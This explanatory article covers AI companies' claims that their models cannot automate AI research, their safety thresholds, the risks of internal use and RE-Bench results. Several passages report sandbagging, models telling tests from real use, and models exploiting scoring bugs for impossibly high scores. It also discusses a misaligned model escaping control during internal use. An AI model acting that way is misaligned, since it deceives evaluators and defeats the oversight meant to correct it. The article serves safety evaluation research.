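# Claims that AI models cannot automate AI research, and the risks of using them inside AI companies

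## What an inability claim is

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI systems. Several leading AI companies have treated it as a possible danger since 2023, reasoning that a company whose models do its research could produce more powerful models faster than anyone learns to make them safe. Their safety policies set a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For years the companies justified going without those safeguards by arguing that the model in question could not automate AI research. This is an inability claim, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm.

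### Research, automation and acceleration

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. The first is coming up with ideas and deciding which are worth trying. The second is designing experiments, which consists largely of writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. The third is running the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run occupies many machines, and engineers watch it and step in when something looks wrong. The fourth is interpreting the results, which often suggest the next idea.

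AI has advanced further in some parts of this work than in others. According to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was writing half of Google's new code by early 2026, but they found little data on how well models help when a training run goes wrong. On research ideas, they cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two proposals would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

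All of this also takes computing power. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week needs them whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Automation is a matter of degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every step. It differs from acceleration, which is the factor by which AI doing research speeds up AI progress. Suppose that coding takes up half of a team's time and that models make it ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast, even though models do nearly all of its coding. That 1.8 is the team's uplift, or how much more it gets done with AI help than without. The acceleration of the company's progress will be lower than the uplift if the extra experiments have to wait for chips.

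AI can also greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, while human researchers stayed in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Six months before, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and objected that it overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A company can therefore be right that its model cannot automate research without having established how much the model speeds research up.

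### The form of the argument

An inability claim is one type of argument used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long used safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described what one could look like for advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrated with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), if the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a credible security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

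Inability is the only one of these arguments that doesn't depend on the surroundings or the robber's character. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe it as the claim that a system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They consider it the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and note that developers at the time mostly relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

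Stripped down, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model able to cause the harm could also do task X.
2. This model fails at X, even after testers have tried hard to make it succeed.
3. So this model cannot cause the harm.

Task X is a proxy task, which stands in for something too dangerous or too slow to test directly. One threat that Clymer and colleagues consider is a model that survives on the internet by earning money. Their proxy is using a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, because a model that cannot do that would also be unable to run a business. For AI research, the direct test would be to let a model run a company's research programme for a year. A proxy might be an engineering problem that takes an expert a few hours.

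Failure on an easier proxy task is stronger evidence that a model cannot cause the harm, provided that the task really is necessary for it. Goemans and colleagues, whose template concerns cyberattacks, therefore tell developers to start with the least sophisticated scenario that could do damage. A model that cannot help with that scenario is unlikely to be dangerous in more sophisticated ones.

A failure on such a test can be much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose testers initially put the chance that a model is capable of the harm at 20%. The task is easy, so a capable model would pass 98% of the time, but an incapable one would also pass 70% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable drops below 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 26%. The developer has then learned little about the danger, but it can no longer use this task to argue that the model is incapable,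 so it needs a harder one. Harder tasks are less obviously necessary for the harm, so failing them is weaker evidence of inability.

Critics of inability claims usually start from an asymmetry that runs in the other direction too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that a success proves the model can do at least this much, while a failure shows only that it did not do the task on this occasion, with these tools and instructions. In the numbers above, suppose that sloppy testing makes capable models fail 30% of the time and incapable ones 50%. A failure then lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 13%, which is too little to justify doing without safeguards.

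### An invented test with a safety margin

Suppose a company wants to show that its new model cannot run research projects unsupervised. Its engineers judge that a model would need to complete, without help, tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Testing only at 40 hours would leave no room for error, so they write tasks that involve repairing broken training code and take a skilled person one, two, four, eight or sixteen hours. They set the threshold for stronger safeguards at completing half of the eight-hour tasks. After the engineers spend a month working on the new model's instructions and tools, it completes half of the two-hour tasks and one in twenty of the eight-hour tasks.

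The company can report that the model is below the threshold. Its safety margin is the factor of 20 between two hours and 40, which has to cover both the testers' mistakes and improvements over time. If somebody finds better tools that let the same model handle jobs four times as long, it reaches eight hours, which triggers the safeguards while the model is still well short of 40. If later models handle jobs twice as long every four months, one will reach eight hours after eight months and 40 hours after about 17. With the better tools as well, a model would reach 40 hours after about nine months.

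Clymer and colleagues recommend margins of this sort, measured on easier versions of the dangerous task or on its components. They think an inability argument can be strong when the margin is large, and cite GPT-2, an early and weak language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot establish an upper bound on ability at all. This disagreement matters far more for a model just under a threshold than for GPT-2, and a company has the most to gain from an inability claim when its model is just under a threshold.

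### Where the argument can break

The argument has three weak points: the proxy task, the elicitation and the time for which the result holds.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that success at the proxy must be necessary for the harm. If a model could cause the harm without succeeding at the proxy, then failure at the proxy doesn't show that the model is safe from causing it. This is easy to imagine in AI research. Two thousand copies of the hypothetical model, each doing two-hour jobs for human researchers, might speed the company up considerably without any of them ever finishing a 40-hour task.

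Proxies can also fail to match the work they stand for. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out the choice of research ideas, and that it is unclear how scores translate into productivity in real workplaces. Scores also need something to be compared with, so METR had human experts attempt the same problems as the models in its 2024 RE-Bench test. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly, and suggest that outsiders check the selection.

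Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. It includes careful instructions, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, so an inability claim based on the 5% result would have been badly wrong. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

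Clymer and colleagues regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available check on whether enough effort has gone into getting a model to do a task. If the model still fails after this training, it probably cannot do the task, at least not in the way the humans did. But it might be able to do it another way, or the demonstrations might be too few or too alike. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not understand well when the method works.

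A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Recognizing a test doesn't mean a model will deliberately fail it, but it removes one reason to trust a failure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had already judged that current tests were generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

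The remaining weakness of an inability claim is that it can become false after the test, however careful the test was. Clymer and colleagues tie every safety case to a deployment window, the period during which the system operates, and require that the model stay incapable throughout, even as it learns from use or people modify it. Developers can retest at intervals or forecast the model's abilities, but both methods depend on warning signs appearing early enough. *Declare and Justify* raises the concern that nobody can predict how long the gap will be between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability, or be sure that there will be a gap.

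According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), models will eventually become capable enough to cross the thresholds, and developers will then have to argue instead that the models will not use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm. Clymer and colleagues likewise rate the inability argument high on practicality but low on scalability, meaning that it stops working for very capable models.

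### Use inside the company

Most discussion of safety testing is about public release. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public gets access. Clymer and colleagues include it among the decisions a safety case should cover, and one of their two examples is a company using powerful AI to automate machine-learning research.

If a model could help customers build a weapon, the company can test it before release and withhold it, because that danger begins once customers have access. A model that can do AI research has its effect inside the company, where its first users are the people building its successor, so a test just before release may come months too late.

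The Indian Express reported that the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased models. Internal use also makes the elicitation premise harder to rely on. A company's own engineers can fine-tune the model and build tools for it every working day, so ordinary use may soon draw more out of the model than the official test did. Barnett and Thiergart add a more serious possibility, that a powerful model with its own aims could escape control during training or internal use, before any decision about release.

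Some companies have begun to test models before using them internally. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, and the review included checks for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities.

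## 2023–2025: Research automation becomes a threshold in company safety policies

AI research automation first appeared in company policy as a concern about theft. On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic (2023) put its own models at ASL-2, defined ASL-3, and only guessed at ASL-4. One guess was a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic had no test for this ability yet, but it planned to test whether a model could replicate, meaning gather resources and keep copies of itself running. A model that succeeded at half of the replication tasks would count as ASL-3.

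OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, rates "model autonomy" on a scale from Low to Critical. A model would reach High if it could do open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a company's working code, and those tasks were a significant step towards a model improving itself. One way to reach Critical was to do AI research without human help, for instance by finding and confirming a change that doubles what a given amount of computing power achieves. OpenAI feared that such a model could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which each improvement makes the system better at improving itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but thought that its Critical thresholds, and its High threshold for autonomy, were too high.

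The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on May 17, 2024. A model would reach the framework's level 1 if wide use of it could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more chips). A level 2 model could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, was mainly concerned about malicious outsiders who might use such a model to build other models.

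The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. METR compared the three that already existed and found that all of them covered automated AI research. Amazon, another of the sixteen, published its framework in February 2025 and set its threshold at full automation, meaning a model that could replace human researchers and develop dangerous new models by itself.

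### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic (2024) turned its guess into a threshold on October 15, 2024. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it caused a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling". The same revision removed replication as a threshold, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability it originally tested for required ASL-3 safeguards.

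On March 31, 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covers replacing an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covers dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calculates what "dramatic" means. Between 2018 and 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2 times a year. Anthropic estimated that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements made after the main training run another factor of 3, which multiplies to about 35 times a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if the world's most capable model made two years of progress at that rate in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times.

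By the same calculation, if the supply of chips kept growing at the old rate, a factor of 4.2 a year, AI would have to speed up research enough for better methods to contribute a factor of about 290 in a year instead of the usual 8.4. At the old pace, that improvement in methods would take about 2.7 years. Anthropic's doubling of overall progress is therefore close to Google DeepMind's original tripling of algorithmic progress.

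OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made self-improvement its own category on April 15, 2025. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate research. OpenAI would recognize this either by a superhuman research agent or, after the fact, by a sustained increase in the speed of progress. Improvements as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model would have to take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI equates that pace with a new generation of models every four weeks.

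Google DeepMind revised its wording twice in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) set the lower level at a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on September 22, removed the word "can" and the example of doubling. A model now reaches the lower level only if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. Actual acceleration is easier to establish than a hypothetical ability, but it has to happen before the model reaches the level. Google DeepMind has alert thresholds that are supposed to warn it beforehand. The upper level became a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

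### One model against seven thresholds

These thresholds measure different things, so a model can be above one and below another. A model could, for example, be excellent at writing and debugging code but poor at deciding what to investigate. Every researcher at its company could give it engineering work and get as much done as if a good mid-career engineer were helping them. If it were left alone with a research question for a week, it would run pointless experiments. Most of the extra experiments its users thought of would have to wait for chips, so the company's models might improve 1.4 times as fast as before, and progress in the rest of the industry would not speed up.

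| Threshold at the end of 2025 | Has the imaginary model crossed it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Yes |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4: full replacement of an entry-level remote researcher | No, it cannot work without direction |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5: two years of progress in one | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1: progress substantially faster than in the past | Unclear, since "substantially" has no figure |
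| Google DeepMind, automation level 1: the work of any AI research team at similar cost | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: full automation, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | No |
| Amazon: full automation of research and development | No |

Small changes to the example would change which thresholds the model crosses. If researchers learned to test their ideas on far fewer chips, and the model's help then raised frontier progress to 2.2 times the old rate, the model would cross AI R&D-5 but not AI R&D-4. Anthropic numbered the levels as though replacing a junior researcher would come first, but the acceleration that METR found at the company in October 2026 came while people still directed the research. A model that did everything a junior researcher does, but at ten times the salary, would cross AI R&D-4 but not Google DeepMind's automation level, because only the latter has a cost condition.

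The thresholds also require different evidence. A company can compare a model with a junior researcher by testing it on a set of tasks. To find out whether a model is as useful as giving every employee an engineer as an assistant, the company has to study its own staff. Measuring acceleration requires a record of progress over months, and a way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more chips or more staff. A model's failure on a benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that it is below AI R&D-4, but much weaker evidence that it is below OpenAI's High or Google DeepMind's acceleration level.

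Google DeepMind acknowledged part of this in September 2025. Testers of weapons-related abilities have to allow for attackers who try harder than they do, but the company did not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than Google itself. It therefore reserved the option of using its own progress, as well as test scores, to judge whether a model had reached the research levels.

### The safeguards attached

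Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all linked research automation to security for model weights. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic required its ASL-3 Security Standard, meant to stop most thieves but not states that target the company specifically. For AI R&D-5, it required at least ASL-4, meant to stop those states as well. Google DeepMind recommended levels 3 and 4 of a security scale developed by RAND, a research organization, but said level 4 would work only if the whole industry adopted it. OpenAI required controls such as restricted access, constant monitoring of its systems and outside audits.

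Good security protects a model from theft, but it does little about the risks from a model that the company's own researchers use every day. Anthropic went furthest in addressing those risks, promising an "affirmative case" at either level. This document would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) and explain how the company has reduced them, for instance by monitoring. This kind of safety case no longer relies on the model lacking the relevant capabilities.

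OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High ability in cybersecurity, but for High self-improvement its guidelines list only security controls. This is odd, because a model that speeds up every researcher is at least as likely to be used heavily inside the company. OpenAI treated High self-improvement mainly as a milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work it would need at Critical. It also listed a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response if a model with High ability in any category could act alone over long periods.

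The strictest limits on further development applied to models rated Critical, the top level of OpenAI's scale. In 2023 OpenAI promised not to develop such a model further unless it had enough mitigations to lower the risk to High. In 2025 it promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security and did not have it, the company would pause training any model at least as capable. Google DeepMind's 2025 policies were looser. In February the company listed a pause as one possible response, and in September it stated that it did not need a safety case to continue developing a model that had reached a research level.

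### Internal use or release

Anthropic's policy covered internal use from the start. In 2023 the company warned that a model might escape "during internal use". It promised that at ASL-3 it would log all internal use of a model, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could not even store a model above a threshold without the required safeguards or equally good interim measures. The testing schedule was less strict, because Anthropic aimed to finish its assessment within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, regardless of when employees started using the model.

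OpenAI's first framework defined deployment as release "for external impact", so its ban on deploying High models without mitigations did not stop employees from using them under tighter security. The 2025 revision extended testing to significant agents that OpenAI used only internally. But if an agent reached High in self-improvement, the framework still set no specific condition on its use beyond the security controls.

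Google DeepMind changed its policy the most. In February 2025, it required a review of the safety case only before making a model generally available. In September, it began requiring one before large-scale internal deployment too, and gave new reasons: models that accelerate research may be better at undermining human control, and companies may be tempted to use them in riskier ways. Small-scale internal use remained exempt, and Google DeepMind did not define "large scale".

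### What a negative finding was worth

All these safeguards applied only if a company found that its model had crossed a threshold. If a model's test results stayed below the warning levels, OpenAI's safety advisers could recommend "no further action". Google DeepMind would deem the severe risk acceptable for both development and deployment, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. Anthropic would keep its existing ASL-2 safeguards. Every company had baseline measures, but it didn't have to add any safeguards for a model just short of a threshold, just as it didn't for a much weaker one.

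Crossing a threshold could place a heavy burden on a company. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees, and Google DeepMind warned that its highest recommended level might substantially slow innovation. OpenAI would have to stop developing its best model after a finding of Critical. The companies also decided for themselves whether they had crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made the decision and had to share their reasoning with the board. At OpenAI, an advisory group made a recommendation that the leadership could reject, and the board could reverse the leadership's decision. Zvi noted that OpenAI's framework would work only if the company honoured its spirit and did not game the metrics.

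Anthropic did the most to counter this incentive. From October 2024, its policy required it to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else to act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI set itself no such requirement, although it acknowledged that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

Even so, Anthropic's burden was initially light. It would rule out both research thresholds if a model failed at an easier checkpoint, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The 2023 policy had also called for tests that would trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective computing power short of the danger. The new policy replaced this fixed margin with informal forecasts, because Anthropic thought the science too immature to support a precise number. In a review on its website of its first year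 under the 2023 policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the resulting risk minimal.

Anthropic could use the checkpoint as evidence that a model was below the threshold only if the model failed it. Once models could do a day's engineering work, Anthropic would have to test for the full threshold and argue directly that they could not replace a junior researcher.

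## November 2024: RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is a set of seven machine-learning problems that METR gave to both AI agents and human experts. An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. METR published the results on November 22, 2024, about five weeks after Anthropic had made research automation a formal threshold. Developers already had tests of programming skill, but METR knew of none that both closely resembled real AI research and included skilled people's results on the same tasks. Without human results for comparison, a company could not tell whether its model scored badly because it was weak or because the test was hard.

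### The seven problems

For each problem, the participant gets a computer, instructions, a starting solution that works badly, and a program that scores the result. The goal is to get the best possible score before time runs out.

| Environment | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script faster without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics chip that calculates running totals | Running time |
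| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, without using division or exponentiation | Loss |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Work out the best design for a large training run from much smaller ones | Loss of the chosen design, and accuracy of the prediction |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2 into a useful chatbot | Win rate against other models' answers |
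| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write instructions and software that get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the Rust language | Share of problems solved |

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, the host sorts RE-Bench's tasks into reducing running time, reducing loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and raising win rates.

The Scaling Law Experiment is the RE-Bench environment closest to a scientific question. According to a copy of the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, participants must choose the size and training length of a model that will use 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, but no experiment may use more than 10¹⁶, a fiftieth of that. AI companies also have to plan large training runs from smaller experiments, because they can't afford to try a large run several times. The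 Scaling Law Experiment is also the only environment in which participants can't see their score.

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a forecast that uses RE-Bench, describes the other tasks as the kind of work that engineers at leading AI companies commonly do, such as writing training scripts and speeding up code.

### How a running time becomes a score

Milliseconds and win rates don't average, so METR converts every result to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution written by a person scores 1:

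normalised score = (starting result − participant's result) ÷ (starting result − reference result)

This version is for tasks where lower is better. For the others, both subtractions run the other way round.

In Optimize a Kernel, the starting program takes 4.76 milliseconds and the reference solution takes 1.6. METR scores solutions by the natural logarithm of their running time, which is 1.56 for the starting program and 0.47 for the reference. A participant who cut the time to 2.5 milliseconds, which has a logarithm of 0.92, would get a normalised score of (1.56 − 0.92) ÷ (1.56 − 0.47), or about 0.59.

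Because the score is logarithmic, every halving of the running time adds about 0.64, and there is no maximum score. Without the logarithm, the participant would have scored 0.72, and even a program that took no time at all would have scored only 1.5. An agent running OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a kernel that took 0.64 milliseconds, which converts to a score of about 1.84. The experts' fastest program took 0.67 milliseconds, which converts to about 1.80.

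A score of 1 therefore means equal to one good solution. It is neither the maximum nor the average human result.

### What the experts achieved in eight hours

METR recruited 61 experts through its professional network, its own hiring process and graduate programmes. They made 71 attempts of eight hours each, about ten per environment. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so most experts made some progress in eight hours but still had room to improve.

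The sample was large for a test in which each attempt takes a specialist a day, but it was small for any single environment, where one unusually good or bad attempt can shift the average. The experts were also new to the code, which matters for any comparison with a company's own staff.

### Two, eight and thirty-two hours

METR tested agents built on o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two kinds of scaffolding. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

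METR split the agents' 32 hours into many short attempts, each starting afresh, and kept the best one. This is called best-of-k sampling, where k is the number of attempts. METR did this because agents did better with several attempts of half an hour or two hours than with one long attempt, in which they tended to get stuck.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company later applied this calculation. The model made 24 attempts at each problem, each limited to two hours. Google DeepMind then repeatedly drew random samples of 16 attempts, equivalent to 32 hours of work, and recorded the highest score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it used the average score instead, because the agent cannot see its scores on that problem and so cannot pick its best attempt.

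A made-up example shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose an agent's half-hour attempts score 0 in 70% of cases, 0.4 in 25% and 0.7 in 5%. The best of four attempts, which take two hours in total, averages 0.36. The best of 16 averages 0.57, and the best of 64 averages 0.69. Extra attempts help less and less because no attempt scores above 0.7.

Suppose that experts spend most of the first two hours reading the code and score close to zero, far behind the agents. After eight hours, they score 0 in 18% of attempts, 0.5 in 58% and 1.5 in 24%, for an average of 0.65. The best of four such attempts averages about 1.17, well ahead of the agents.

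In METR's data, agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them a large early lead, but they were poor at building on what they had learned, while the experts learned during each eight-hour attempt. Beyond eight hours, METR used best-of-k for people as well, so the 32-hour human score combines separate eight-hour attempts. The experts' further gain therefore came from the variety of their approaches, and the score doesn't measure what one person could do in four days.

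Agents also cost much less than experts for the same amount of time. An eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while METR paid an expert about $1,855 on average. For that amount, an agent could have run for about 120 hours. More attempts would not have helped the agents of 2024 much, since their scores were already levelling off, but a company deciding whether to use a model cares about its cost at least as much as its speed.

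### What METR concluded

METR concluded that the agents of 2024 knew a great deal about machine learning and worked quickly and cheaply, but fell behind experts when both had a working day or longer. Better scaffolding might have raised the agents' scores, so METR did not present them as an upper limit on the models' abilities. It also warned that an agent could match experts on all seven problems and still be far from automating AI research, which involves longer projects and less convenient feedback.

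These two warnings concern different errors, since poor elicitation can make evaluators underestimate a model and unrealistically convenient tasks can make them overestimate it. METR had already run into the elicitation problem in September 2024, when it tested o1-preview and could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. In January 2025, it further discussed how hard it is to base a safety argument on a model's lack of capability.

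So a score far below the experts', after serious elicitation, would be good evidence that a model cannot replace research engineers.

### How the problems differ from research

RE-Bench differs from real research mostly in ways that make agents look better than they would at work. As with any easy proxy task, failure is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can't do the real work than success is that it can.

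An AI research project can last months, but the agents' advantage in METR's data had disappeared by eight hours. A developer that tested its agent only with a two-hour budget would have concluded in 2024 that the agent was far better than an expert.

Fast feedback also favours agents. A RE-Bench participant can see the result of a change within minutes, so an agent's speed at writing code lets it run many more experiments than a person. That speed helps little when each experiment takes a week. When METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, it found impressive research abilities in the environments that give the model accurate information about its own performance. METR considered those abilities important enough to monitor closely, but a model that needs such information would do less well on tasks without a scoring program.

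RE-Bench's codebases are small and its instructions contain nearly everything a participant needs to know, whereas a researcher at a company works with a large codebase whose oddities only experienced colleagues understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with experienced maintainers on a few real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The RE-Bench experts were outsiders too, so an agent that beats them may still be much slower than a company's own engineers. This is another reason that an agent's failure on RE-Bench is more informative than its success. A model with long access to a company's code might close some of the gap, but RE-Bench can't measure how much.

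Clear scores help agents because they make best-of-k possible. If an agent produces fifty bad solutions and one good one, the scoring program will find the good one. In research on a new question, somebody has to work out which result to believe. Bad work can also get a high score. In August 2025 METR reported that AI systems often wrote code that passed automatic scoring but was not ready for use, because of problems with testing, formatting or general quality. Two months earlier, it had described recent models exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. Such exploits make a model look more capable than it is unless evaluators catch them.

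Kwa and colleagues tried to measure these differences together. They listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each of METR's tasks had. The tasks in RE-Bench and HCAST, a larger set of software tasks, averaged 3.2 features, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by roughly eight percentage points on tasks of the same length.

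That is a large effect, but it offers a company little lasting reassurance, because success rates rose about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. The estimate also comes only from tasks tidier than a research paper, so nobody knows whether the same slope holds for one. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, which used GPT-5.4 to grade the properties of the same tasks, concluded that simple, measurable properties do not easily explain what AI agents are unusually good at.

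### Ways RE-Bench can understate a model's effect

Other features of the benchmark, including elicitation and the limit on time instead of money, make an inability claim look stronger than it is. A more basic problem is that the agent works alone, while in practice a researcher can give a model the parts it does well and correct its mistakes. A model could therefore fail all seven problems and still speed up the researchers who use it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR acknowledged that a later test also left out this kind of collaboration, and sketched a hypothetical curve in which people and AI working together do better than either alone.

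RE-Bench doesn't test whether agents can decide what to study, manage a training run on thousands of chips or explain results to colleagues. Google DeepMind argues that because RE-Bench covers only a small part of what researchers do, a model that scores low on it is unlikely to accelerate AI progress meaningfully.

As with other benchmarks, low scores on RE-Bench are weaker evidence that a model can't accelerate AI research than that it can't fully automate it. A model that is bad at writing kernels might still save researchers a lot of time by finding errors in their experiments, which none of the seven scores measures.

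Scoring results as pass or fail can also hide progress. When Kwa and colleagues included RE-Bench in their larger study, they counted a run as successful only if it reached the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that had improved from no progress to just below that score would appear not to have improved, so a developer could get very little warning before its model started to pass.

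### MLE-bench and PaperBench

OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in October 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The benchmark automatically grades an agent's entries and ranks them against those of the original human entrants. The best agent OpenAI tested, which used o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

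MLE-bench covers far more problems than RE-Bench, and its human results came free from past competitions. But the entrants often had months to work and used whatever computers they had, so they did not face the same conditions as the agent. Models may also have been trained on online discussions of these competitions. Most of the tasks are ordinary machine learning and only distantly related to building a better language model.

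PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, comes closer to a whole research project. According to Chan and colleagues, agents have to replicate papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, from scratch. OpenAI used 20 papers and split the replications into 8,316 small requirements, which a language model graded. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met an average of 21% of the requirements. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1.

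Replication requires an agent to write a larger codebase and plan further ahead than RE-Bench does, so a failure is less surprising and supports a weaker claim about what agents can't do. Replication still doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question, because the original paper supplies it. RE-Bench had the advantage of measuring people and agents on the same problems over the same number of hours, which made it useful to companies that had defined their thresholds in terms of human researchers. Amazon used it in 2025 to evaluate its Nova Premier model, and Google DeepMind used it for its Gemini models.

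### How models caught up

The 2024 results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a RE-Bench score of 0.60 at the time forecasters made their predictions for 2025. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, slightly above the reference solutions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists how often single runs succeeded, based on run logs that METR made public. These rates use the stricter measure, which requires a run to match the average expert after about eight hours.

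| Model | Release | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |

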